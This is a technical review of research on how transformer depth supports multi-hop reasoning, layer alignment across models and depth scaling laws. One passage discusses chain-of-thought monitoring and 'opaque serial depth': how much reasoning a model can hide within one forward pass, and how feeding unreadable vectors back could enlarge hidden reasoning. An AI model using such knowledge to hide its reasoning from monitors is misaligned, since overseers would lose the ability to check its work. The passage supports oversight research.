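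Multi-hop questions require many training examples mostly because relations can be combined in many ways. When every four-hop question used the same first two relations, 20,000 examples were enough.

The order of training also made a large difference. Yao and colleagues tried a curriculum that began with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and four-hop ones. With this curriculum, the model needed only 100,000 four-hop questions from the large dataset, plus 132,000 shorter ones. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less. Under the curriculum, the model first learned to find the first intermediate person in its lowest layers, and later stages of training added the next lookups in the layers above. Without the curriculum, the lookups for the first three hops appeared at about the same time, roughly 17,000 steps into a 40,000-step run.

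Additional layers did not reduce the amount of data needed. On the small dataset, models with the dimensions of GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, which have 24 and 36 layers, needed as many questions as the 12-layer model. Having too few layers did hurt, as these accuracies on the small dataset show:

| Question | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
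| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The models need three, four and five layers to reach 90% accuracy, one more for each added hop. They need three, four and four to reach 80%, the threshold Yao and colleagues use when measuring how much training data is needed. Yao and colleagues describe the depth experiment as preliminary, and three chain lengths are too few to show whether the required depth grows linearly or logarithmically with the number of hops. The shallow models also trained on just enough data for a 12-layer model, and might have done better with more.

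Causal patching gives better evidence of what the models do. In the 12-layer model trained on four-hop questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the vector at the last token with one from a question that differed in a single intermediate person. Changing the first person mattered mostly in layer 1, and changing the second mostly in layers 2 and 3. The third and fourth followed in higher layers. The model was composing computation, following the links one at a time.

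### Why the model does not combine facts in pairs

Yao and colleagues also offer a proof that depth has to grow in proportion to the number of hops. In their questions, the relations come first and the starting person last. The model can process the relations before it reads the name, but then it has to pass the result to the last four tokens. If the attention weights do not depend on the name, each head in each layer passes one vector to each of those tokens. With L layers, H heads per layer, d numbers per vector and p bits per number, the model can pass at most 4LpdH bits.

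For some sets of relations, a chain of k relations can lead from people to answers in at least (3/2)ᵏ different ways. Telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits, so 4LpdH must be at least k/2, which gives

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

For a fixed width, the minimum depth grows linearly with k, but very slowly. With 768 numbers per vector, 12 heads and 16 bits per number, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula would not require a second layer until the chain had more than 1.2 million hops. The formula therefore cannot explain why four hops took four or five layers. Yao and colleagues also do not settle whether the result holds when attention does depend on the name.

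The location of the links is a more likely explanation. Pairing works on Sanford and colleagues' task because every link has a token in the prompt, so the model can extend each link before determining whether it is on the path. A question about Jennifer's instructor has no token for the instructor, so the model has no position at which to prepare the next step until it has identified that person.

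The model could instead combine neighbouring relations, such as "teacher of the instructor", before it reads the name. But the result would need an entry for everyone who might be in that position, which is 100 people in the large dataset, while the cup problem only needs an entry for where each of five cups goes. A vector of 768 numbers could probably hold the larger table, but learning to build and combine such tables seems much harder than learning successive lookups. Linear growth for recalled facts is therefore compatible with logarithmic growth for links in the prompt.

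### Intermediate answers in pretrained models

Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin and tested whether it used the intermediate answer, Texas. When they replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model composes computation on this prompt. They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

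In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Eden Biran and colleagues helped explain why language models often fail two-hop questions. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) summarise the findings in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning. Early layers identify the intermediate answer, and later layers use it to complete the second hop. In many of the failures, the first hop finished late. Biran and colleagues corrected some of these failures by copying a vector from a higher layer back into a lower one, so that the model ran the layers in between again.

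If a model resolves the first hop late, it may fail the second even when many layers remain, because the fact it needs may be stored only in earlier layers.

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial facts and found a pattern that fits this explanation. The models could use a fact in the second hop of a new question only if it had been the second hop of a training question. Training on the fact alone, or as a first hop, was not enough.

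Larger models have similar trouble with newly learned facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o on fictional facts. The models could combine two facts without writing out their reasoning if the facts had appeared together in training or were in the prompt. If they had learned the two facts separately, they could combine them only by writing out the steps.

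Success also depends on the kind of intermediate answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Sohee Yang and colleagues left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The best models scored 80% when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Both kinds of question have two hops, so the number of layers alone cannot account for the difference.

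### How many hops frontier models manage

Recent models can follow longer chains without writing anything before the answer. One way to make shortcuts unlikely is to join unrelated facts through numbers, for example by asking who won a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of some element. These are accuracies on such questions:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
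| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models tested scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. But when the prompt included tables of the relevant facts, and repeated the question and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. It therefore had enough layers for four lookups in a row, and recalling the facts was the harder part.

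GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, does much better. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts, telling both models to answer at once. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens. Four of the prompts asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one who gave his name to a certain city's airport, and the prompts described that city in increasingly indirect ways:

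| How the prompt identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The last capital downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm given as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle up to roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol up to two or three. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the drop in the last row probably comes from the length of the chain. But the test was informal, with only 20 to 50 attempts per prompt.

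*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that Astra solved every problem in a set of lookup problems with up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 solved 63%. If the links are in the prompt, this is less surprising than following five hops through obscure facts, because Sanford and colleagues' construction handles ten hops in five layers.

Those lookup problems are part of a broader set of tests in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The paper estimates how long a person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time without written reasoning. The estimate is about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra. Astra solved too many of the real tasks, so its estimate relies on adding hypothetical longer ones that it is assumed to fail. Minutes of human work do not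 translate into layers, because a person may spend them on calculations that a model can do in parallel.

None of these results shows how many layers a hop takes in Astra. OpenAI says the depth of the model's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so Subramani doubts that depth alone can explain the improvement. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, discusses rumours that Astra is a looped model. Subramani suggests that if it is, it may get several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, so it wouldn't need a second copy in later layers.

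### Correct answers with flat depth use

A model can answer multi-hop questions correctly even if its measured use of depth doesn't rise much with the number of hops. With pairing, going from two links to eight in the letters example adds only two layers, a change that a test with 20 examples per level could easily miss. Some calculations don't need to be done in sequence. A model can work out 4 + 9 − 5 + 2 by adding the signed numbers in any order. Pan and colleagues describe research in which models treated arithmetic problems this way even when the order mattered. The models did well on problems that followed a fixed template, but their performance collapsed when the statements came in random order.

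A model that has memorised a shortcut, such as a direct association between Dallas and Austin, doesn't need the intermediate steps. In one set of experiments that Pan and colleagues review, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed questions with such shortcuts. Some questions in MQuAKE, on which the depth score stayed flat, may also have shortcuts because they are about real people and places.

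A model can also do part of the work at earlier tokens. In the questions that Ye and colleagues used, the starting entity came first and the two relations followed. They copied the vector at the first relation's token into a different question. If the vector held the intermediate answer, the model should apply the new question's second relation to that answer. It did so mainly when they copied the vector in the middle layers, around layer 5 of 8. The model had completed the first hop before the end of the question, where it only had to look up the result. Yao and colleagues' questions end with the name, so the model has to do all the hops at the last token.

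The limit on sequential steps still applies when a model works at earlier tokens, but where the work happens affects what an experiment can detect. Measuring only the last token may show just the final lookup, and starting to measure partway through the answer may miss the chain completely.

### Chain of thought adds steps outside the stack

Each token a model writes passes through every layer, so written reasoning adds sequential steps. It also lets the model use facts stored in the lowest layers again. Once the model has written the name of Jennifer's instructor, it can look up the instructor's teacher in the low layers that store that fact, even if it found the instructor's name only in a late layer of the previous pass.

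*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that writing intermediate steps lets transformers, especially shallow ones, do sequential computation they otherwise can't. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens to follow k hops, unless it is very wide.

Written steps can be an inefficient substitute for layers. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that about log n additional layers are enough to track a state through n changes, but that, under standard conjectures, writing log n tokens does not give a fixed-depth model this ability. The advantage of writing is that a model can produce thousands of tokens without any change to its layers.

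In the tests of GPT-6 Astra, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question raised its accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The numbers were the same whatever the model computed, so they could not carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. Instead, they gave the model more positions at which to work in parallel, much like the blank tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof.

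The limit on sequential steps also matters for people who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the longest sequence of basic operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can perform between readable outputs. In an ordinary transformer, the count restarts with every token the model writes. They calculate upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest Gemma 3 model they examined and 11,662 for the largest. Most of these operations are small steps in sums over long vectors, so thousands of them may amount to only a few hops. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a version of the measure that AI companies could report.

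If a problem needs more sequential steps than a model can do in one pass, the model has to write some of the intermediate results as text or fail to solve it. Shorter reasoning can stay hidden, and a model that manages four or five hops in a pass can do a fair amount of it before each token. Longer reasoning is visible only if people can understand the text. If a model fed an unreadable vector back into its first layer instead of a token, the hidden reasoning could grow with every pass instead of being limited to what fits in one.

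## Whether a deeper model is a stretched version of a shallower one

A model can combine several facts in one forward pass without using its deepest layers, so researchers have to compare models of different depths to find out what extra layers add. If the deeper model composes more computation, some of its layers should have no counterpart in the shallower one, whereas if it spreads the same computation across more layers, its layers should match those at the same relative depth in the shallower model.

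### Predicting one model's layers from another's

Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map f that predicts the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's on the same text. That makes 28 × 48 = 1,344 maps. They then measured each map's relative error:

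error = ‖h_large − f(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖

A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and a map that always predicted a vector of zeros would have an error of 1.

The two models need the same tokenizer so that their vectors line up token by token. They also have to be trained independently, because a small model trained to imitate the large one might resemble it for that reason alone. Fitting the maps took 80 GPU-days, so the experiment covers only one pair of models.

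The errors form a clear diagonal, with layers at the same relative depth predicting each other best. On an exact diagonal, layer 14 of the smaller model would match layer 24 of the larger one, since both are halfway up. Csordás and colleagues had reasoned that if the larger model did new computation, that computation should be hard to predict from the smaller model, so only about as many layers should be predictable as the smaller model has. About 20 of the larger model's 48 layers would then have no good match, and its early layers would match the layers with the same number in the smaller model. The researchers conclude that the larger model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller one.

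### Why a diagonal leaves room for new computation

Both models start from the same tokens and end with a vector that predicts the same next token, so their first layers should resemble each other, as should their last, whatever happens in between. Suppose the 48-layer model's first 14 layers matched the smaller model's first 14 one to one, its last 14 matched the smaller model's last 14, and the 20 layers between them did new computation. It would compose far more than the smaller model, but their top layers would still match. The pattern that Csordás and colleagues expected from new computation is therefore too strict. A more realistic sign would be a bend in the diagonal, with early layers matching at the same index and a stretch of poorly predicted layers in the middle.

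A diagonal also shows only which layer of the smaller model best predicts each layer of the larger one, and even the best prediction can be poor. If half of what the larger model represents at layer 30 had no counterpart in the smaller model, every map would miss that half, but the rest would still produce a diagonal.

The size of the error can't settle this, because the two models differ in width as well as depth. The smaller model's residual stream has 1,536 dimensions and the larger model's has 5,120, so a linear map from the smaller to the larger can reach at most 1,536 independent directions and may miss features that have nothing to do with depth. This limit is the same for every layer of the smaller model, so it cannot have created the diagonal. A low error can also mislead, because a map could achieve one by predicting only the stream's few outlier entries and still miss most of the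 features.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two models go through similar states in a similar order, but much weaker evidence that the larger one computes nothing new. A more decisive test would be to remove the unpredicted part of the larger model's stream and see which answers change.

### Comparisons across more models

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the vector at the last token after every layer. For each text, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar vectors at that layer. Two layers from different models count as similar if their lists overlap, so the method works for models of any width and needs no map between them.

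For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of their ten neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none. The two matching layers are 31% and 48% of the way up their models, so a good match does not require exactly equal relative depth. Over all pairs of models, though, the most similar layers were never far from equal relative depth. This fits the finding by Hu and colleagues that Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes pass the same thresholds at roughly the same fraction of their depth.

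Wolfram and Schein found a statistically significant diagonal for every pair of models, but their test counts a wide band of layers as the diagonal. For models with 32 and 80 layers, the match for layer 10 of the shallower model can be anywhere from layer 10 to layer 58 of the deeper one. That band includes both layer 10, the match at equal index, and layer 25, the match at equal relative depth. The test therefore confirms that the models' states follow a shared order, but it cannot distinguish stretching from the pattern expected from composition.

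Wolfram and Schein compared the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B with the 32-layer Mistral 7B and found that the early layers matched almost one to one. Llama's middle layers corresponded to far fewer layers in Mistral, and the late layers all resembled one another. The researchers describe this pattern as typical, with the first 15 to 20 layers generally matching one to one across models.

Uniform stretching would match every Mistral layer to 2.5 Llama layers throughout. If the first 15 to 20 layers match one to one instead, the other 60 to 65 Llama layers correspond to only 12 to 17 Mistral layers, or about four or five each. The early layers therefore behave as composition predicts, with the same low-level features at the same layer numbers. The middle layers are ambiguous because Llama may take four small steps there where Mistral takes one, or it may compute things that Mistral doesn't while still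 resembling Mistral's middle layers more than any others. Wolfram and Schein suggest that middle layers do abstract, optional work, which smaller models compress.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, also found a bend when they trained small networks to reconstruct each layer of one model as a weighted mixture of the layers of another. They compared 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the weight lay near the line of equal relative depth, but when the models differed in depth, it curved away from that line around the middle. The correspondence was less clear for pairs involving Gemma.

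Each layer also drew on a band of several layers in the other model, and results got worse when Sudakov and colleagues allowed only one. When they predicted a larger model from a smaller one, the vector closest to the reconstruction belonged to the right prompt 81% of the time, compared with 69% when they paired layers by relative depth. Results also improved when the weights could vary with the input. Equal relative depth is therefore a fair approximation but not an exact rule. The band is less surprising, since neighbouring layers have similar streams. The method also uses one map between the two models' features for all layers, so mixing several layers may partly make up for differences that a separate map for each layer would have handled.

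Some methods would find stretching in any pair of models of different depths. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) uses weights to match layers between models. Every layer in one model must distribute the same total weight, and every layer in the other must receive an equal share. If the models have 28 and 48 layers, each of the 28 must be matched to more than one of the 48, even if 20 of the 48 have no real counterpart.

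### How far each layer turns the stream

Comparing states between models does not show how a model gets from one state to the next. To study this, Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the residual stream before and after each layer. They wanted to know which of their three regimes best describes language models: compositional assembly, procedural assembly (small steps along a smooth path) or ensemble averaging.

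In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers each turn the stream by close to 90 degrees, and most of the layers between them turn it by roughly 26 degrees each. To see whether this varied by input, Liu and colleagues clustered about 2 million tokens of web text by the 24 angles for each token, and found two clusters. In the larger one, which contains 99.6% of the tokens, the middle layers all turn the stream by similar amounts. In the smaller one, the stream stops changing early. The tokens they checked from the smaller cluster were the first tokens of documents.

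The first token of a document has no earlier context for the layers to use, so these tokens are poor evidence of the early settling that compositional assembly predicts for simple inputs. But even if the stream turns evenly, that does not mean every token needs the same amount of computation. Gupta and colleagues found that predictions of words such as "the" settle many layers before predictions of nouns, so the stream may keep turning after the prediction has settled.

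The even pattern is also not universal. Contributions in Llama 3.1 70B drop sharply halfway through the layers, and in OPT, an older family of models from Meta, the last few layers behave differently from the earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues then compared Pythia models of different depths. Excluding the first and last layers, the average turn per layer falls roughly as 1/depth, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves how far each one turns the stream and leaves the total turn about the same. Dilution alone would produce a slower decline. In the earlier example with independent vectors, the total turn grows as the square root of depth, so doubling the number of layers reduces the average turn by only 29%. The steeper decline in Pythia is good evidence for spreading, but deeper Pythia models are also wider and have more parameters, so depth may not be the only cause.

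Procedural assembly and averaging both predict smaller steps but differ on their direction. Under procedural assembly, the stream follows a smooth path, so consecutive layers should push it in nearly the same direction. Liu and colleagues found only weak correlations between the contributions of neighbouring layers, which suggests averaging. They did not consider this conclusive, because they did not know how strong the correlation would be in a network known to follow a smooth path.

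### How the loss falls under each kind of spreading

The two kinds of spreading also predict different loss curves. Averaging leads to the 1/n law described earlier. Each of n layers moves the stream 1/n of the way and makes an error of about 1/n. Independent errors add up to about √n × 1/n = 1/√n, and squaring this gives 1/n. If the errors all pointed the same way, they would add up to about 1, and extra layers would bring no improvement.

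A well-trained network on a smooth path does better. Each layer steps in the right direction, and the only error comes from moving in a straight line where the path curves. A step of length 1/n departs from the curve by about 1/n². If these errors are independent, the total error is √n × 1/n² = 1/n^1.5, and the loss, which scales as the square of the error, falls as 1/n³. Even if the errors all pointed the same way, the loss would fall as 1/n².

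To see how much this matters, suppose that limited depth adds 0.10 to the loss of a 40-layer model. These are the amounts it would add at the same width with more layers:

| Layers | Averaging (1/n) | Smooth path (1/n³) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 80 | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| 160 | 0.025 | 0.002 |

Under averaging, going from 40 to 80 layers lowers the loss by 0.05, which reduces perplexity by about 5%. The next 80 layers lower the loss by half as much. Adding layer 41 lowers it by about 0.0024 and adding layer 81 by about 0.0006, so doubling the depth cuts the improvement from one more layer to about a quarter.

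### Fitting the law to language models

To find the curve for real models, Liu and colleagues split the loss into separate parts for width m, depth n and number of training tokens D:

loss = a/mᵖ + b/n^q + c/D^r + L₀

L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, because text is never fully predictable. This formula was fitted to data that other researchers reconstructed from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text.

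The fitted exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth, 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The formula's predictions differed from the actual loss by 0.4% on average, and were equally accurate on points left out of the fit. When Liu and colleagues did not count the first and last layers, which seem to do a different job, the depth exponent fell to 1.1 ± 0.2, closer to 1.

These values are far from 3, which is strong evidence against a fully trained smooth path. The exponent itself is less certain. Within one standard error of the 1.2 ± 0.3 estimate, doubling the depth could leave anywhere from 35% to 54% of the depth part. Liu and colleagues also refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the data and got an average depth exponent of 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.02. This is hard to reconcile with the main fit, whose estimate is 0.2 higher and whose error is fifteen times as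 large. The fitting procedure may have moved very little from its starting values in each resample, which would make the exponent look more certain than it is.

The effects of depth and width are also hard to separate in these data, because the larger Chinchilla models are both deeper and wider. According to Liu and colleagues, the models' depth grows roughly as the 0.67 power of their width. A depth term with an exponent of 1.2 therefore falls roughly as width to the power −0.8, which is close to the fitted width term. Only models that deviate from this trend allow the fit to separate the two terms. Training models that differ only in depth would be a cleaner test.

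Liu and colleagues excluded the 40 points with the highest loss, leaving 203. Most of the excluded points came from early in training and did not follow the same power law. Excluding more points gave similar exponents, so this choice probably matters less than the overlap between depth and width. The fit also assumes a formula that leaves out any interaction between depth, width and training, which Liu and colleagues expect to be small in large models.

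### Students that imitate a deeper teacher

Language models aren't known to follow a smooth path, so Liu and colleagues built small networks whose path they could control. A "teacher" with 128 layers and random weights turned random input vectors into probabilities for 128 possible outputs. The researchers trained "students" with 6 to 48 layers to reproduce those probabilities. The networks had residual connections and MLPs but no attention, and all had a width of 32, so a student could fail to match the teacher only because it had fewer layers.

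In one version, all the teacher's layers shared the same weights, so its residual stream followed a smooth path. In the other, each layer had its own random weights, and the stream moved more like a random walk. A student with fewer layers cannot follow a random walk step by step, because each of its layers has to replace several unrelated steps.

With the random-walk teacher, the students' loss fell roughly as 1/depth. Their middle layers resembled those of language models: the turns were even across layers and shrank as 1/depth, and the contributions of neighbouring layers were nearly unrelated. With the smooth teacher, the exponent on 1/depth in the loss rose towards 3 as training progressed.

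Liu and colleagues then put two MLPs in succession in each student layer, which lets the layer follow a curve more accurately. This raised the exponent to about 4 for the smooth teacher but left it near 1 for the random walk. The difference is convincing evidence that the two teachers produce different regimes, because the added accuracy helps only if the path is a smooth curve.

However, the smooth teacher also gave an exponent near 1 when its output probabilities were sharply peaked. The students then learned so slowly that most of their error came from incomplete training. Language models often predict sharply peaked distributions too, and developers usually stop training while the loss is still falling. Liu and colleagues argue that their formula puts the effects of limited training in the data term, so the depth term should describe converged models. But in their small networks, limited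 training changed the depth exponent. An exponent of 1 is therefore much better evidence against a smooth path in a fully trained model than in a partly trained one.

None of the teachers had a task with a known hierarchy of steps, so this experiment compares two ways of spreading computation across layers and does not test composition.

### Other ways to get a power law

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other mechanisms that produce the same loss curve. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan describe one in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025). In their task, each prompt contains input vectors x with labels y = w · x, where w is a hidden vector that changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to infer w from the examples and predict the label of a new input. It uses linear attention, which weights tokens by dot products without the softmax used in ordinary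 attention.

After training, each layer of this model carries out one step of gradient descent: it takes the error that the earlier layers left and corrects part of it. With a suitable step size, the error that remains after n layers in a direction where the inputs have variance λ is about

(1 − λ/λ_max)ⁿ

where λ_max is the variance in the strongest direction. If a direction has half that variance, five layers reduce its error to 3%. If it has 1% of that variance, five layers still leave 95%, and halving the error takes 69 layers. The total loss combines many such directions, and when their variances follow a power law, so does the loss. Its exponent depends on how much of the answer lies in the weak directions, which is a property of the data.

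In this theory, one layer is enough for very long prompts if the inputs vary equally in every direction or always favour the same directions. In the second case, the model can store the right correction for each favoured direction in its weights, but it then fails on data with a different pattern. Extra layers keep helping only when the favoured directions change from prompt to prompt, because the model then needs a general method.

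This spreads the same computation across layers, since every layer repeats the same kind of correction, but it is not ensemble averaging, because each layer's correction depends on the earlier ones. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* reports experiments with the same kind of linear model, in which the depth exponent ranged from 1.12 to 3.31 depending on the data. Since 1.12 is well within the margin of error of the Chinchilla fit, the fitted exponent alone does not show that layers average.

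That study's main argument is that softmax makes averaging the more likely explanation. Softmax lets attention put nearly all its weight on a few relevant tokens. A single softmax layer completely solved the task of copying the label of the input closest to a new one. The researchers then made the task harder by requiring the average label of the two closest inputs. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers, at a much higher loss. With softmax, the loss kept falling roughly as 1/depth towards a floor, regardless of the data distribution.

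The correct weights in the harder task are exactly one half for each of the two closest inputs and zero for the rest. Softmax gives more weight to whichever input scores higher, so it can rarely produce two equal weights, and each layer misses in a slightly different way. The model's prediction is the average of its layers' predictions. With A for the average squared error of one layer and C for the average product of the errors of two different layers, squaring the average error over L layers gives

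loss = A/L + C(L − 1)/L = C + (A − C)/L

If A is 0.5 and C is 0.1, the loss is 0.5 with one layer, 0.2 with four and 0.15 with eight. It cannot fall below 0.1, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the layers share. The formula holds for any set of errors, but it produces a 1/L law only if A and C stay about the same as the number of layers grows. In the experiments, both approached constant values.

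This is a plausible account of how similar layers could arise, but the model's design builds in much of the result. In the main experiments, every layer reads the same unchanged context and the model averages the results, so no layer can build on another. The researchers later let each layer read a stream that earlier layers had changed, and still saw roughly inverse-depth scaling beyond a moderate depth. However, the task needs only one round of finding and averaging, so composition offers no advantage. The researchers also caution that the same mechanism may not operate in full language models.

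### Groups of layers that share a job

Composition and averaging can also occur in the same model. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form functional groups, where the layers within a group average and each group does one job and passes its result to the next. On the Dallas prompt, for example, one group might find Texas and a higher one might use it to find Austin. A model twice as deep could have the same two groups, each with twice as many layers. It would name Austin more reliably, and its loss would still follow the 1/n law, but it could not perform an additional step.

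As an illustration, Liu and colleagues used a form of causal patching on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the tokens of the landmark's name so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored one vector at a time from a normal run. In Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, the prediction recovered when they restored a vector at the landmark's tokens in a group of earlier layers, or at "downtown" in a group of later layers. The amount of recovery fluctuated within each group, which they interpret as a sign of noisy, redundant computation.

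The two groups are good evidence that the model moves information in stages, but weaker evidence of averaging within each stage. A restored vector contains everything the lower layers have added at that token, so restoring it can work at many successive layers even if only one of them did the important computation.

Liu and colleagues tried the same prompt on six Pythia models with 6 to 36 layers, which could have shown whether the groups grow with depth. The five smaller models gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without the noise, so there was nothing to trace. Liu and colleagues then used published results for three other models with 28 to 48 layers, where each group seemed to take up roughly the same share of the layers from model to model.

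The comparisons by Wolfram and Schein suggest that the groups grow at different rates. If the first 15 to 20 layers match one to one across models, the lowest groups stay about the same size, and most of the extra layers go to the middle. Layer matching cannot show whether these extra layers enlarge the existing middle groups or form new ones.

Pure averaging within groups must also be reconciled with Kim and Lim's finding that Pythia-6.9B performs much worse when neighbouring layers run in parallel. Unless most of that drop comes from pairs whose layers belong to different groups, the layers within a group must depend on one another more than averaging allows.

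## What extra layers buy when the parameter count is fixed

Csordás and colleagues found that depth was a highly significant predictor of test scores (p < 0.0001) across 132 base models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. Their linear regression predicted a model's score from its number of layers, the width of its residual stream and the width of the inner layer of its MLPs. Depth remained highly significant when they allowed for differences between model families. We would expect extra layers to do little for scores if deeper models mostly stretched out the work of shallower ones. The paper concludes that making models deeper does make them better, even though they do not seem to use their depth efficiently.

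The regression supports a weaker conclusion. At a fixed width, every added layer adds parameters. A standard layer of width 4,096 has about 200 million, so going from 32 to 64 layers increases the stack from 6.4 to 12.9 billion. Csordás and colleagues left total parameter count out of the regression because it correlates so closely with the other variables, so part of the effect they attribute to depth comes from having a bigger model.

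The regression also doesn't control for the amount of training text, the release date or the total compute. A developer who builds an 80-layer model usually trains it with more compute than a 32-layer one, and often on more or better text. Comparing models within a family removes some of these differences, since they tend to share data and methods, but the larger models still take more compute to train. To isolate the effect of depth, researchers have to add layers and make the model narrower to keep the parameter count fixed.

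### Trading width for depth

A transformer with L layers, width d and a vocabulary of V tokens has roughly

12Ld² + 2Vd parameters

The first term counts the weights in the layers, and the second counts those in the two tables that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into predictions. Because the first term contains the square of the width, a model with four times as many layers has to be about half as wide to keep the same parameter count. The aspect ratio is the width divided by the number of layers. At about 400 million parameters, a model with 16 layers and a width of 1,216 has an aspect ratio of 76, and one with 70 layers and a width of 640 has a ratio of about 9.

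Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded in 2020 that, within reasonable limits, a model's loss depends only weakly on its shape. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues studied depth in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They trained three groups of models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Within each group, they offset the parameters added by extra layers by shrinking the inner layer of every MLP, and kept the width of the residual stream the same.

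In every group, the single-layer model had 1.6 to 2 times the perplexity of the best model. The best models had 5, 12 and 24 layers, but most of the improvement came from the first few added layers. Adding more began to hurt once the inner layer of the MLPs was narrower than the residual stream.

Petty and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on four tests of compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar words and structures in new ways. For example, a model that has seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence has to interpret a sentence where it is the object. Deeper models generally did better. On one of the tests, accuracy levelled off at 4 to 6 layers, and on two others at 2 to 4. Depth helped mostly with familiar words in new roles. Even the deep models failed on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training.

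Csordás and colleagues cite Petty and colleagues as finding that depth does not help with compositional generalisation, which is too strong. When Petty and colleagues compared models at equal perplexity, deeper ones still did better, at least up to six layers, though the benefit ran out early. These tests also measure something different from composition across layers. A model might need only a few layers to interpret a new sentence but many more to follow a chain of facts.

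### Ten designs at one size

Petty and colleagues connected layers in one way. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of connecting them in *DepthBench* to see whether the connections determine how much depth helps. Their main models had about 400 million parameters each and trained on 8 billion tokens of educational web text. They trained each design at depths from 16 to 32 layers, and the three most informative designs also at 42 and 70 layers. For most designs, they tried several learning rates, which set the size of the training updates, and used the best.

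In the ordinary pre-norm models, the loss rose steadily from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32, a 2.3% increase in perplexity. The shallowest model was the best, so the optimum may lie below 16 layers. Petty and colleagues' best model at a similar size had 24 layers, but their deeper models did not have narrower residual streams. That fits a suggestion by Csordás and colleagues that the stream's width may be an important bottleneck, because if late layers work independently, everything they need has to be in the stream at the same time.

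Four of the designs change where or how the model normalises, including LayerNorm Scaling, which shrinks the inputs to deeper layers. None of the four improved steadily with depth. Full attention residuals and hyper-connections, which both change what a layer can read from the layers below it, did improve steadily.

### Reading earlier layers directly

In a pre-norm model, each sublayer reads the sum of the embedding and all earlier sublayers' outputs, with equal weight on each. Attention residuals, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, developed for the Kimi models, replace this sum with a weighted average. With v₀ for the embedding and v₁, v₂ and so on for the outputs of the earlier sublayers, *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the rule as

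input = Σ αᵢvᵢ

αᵢ = exp(q · Norm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(q · Norm(vⱼ))

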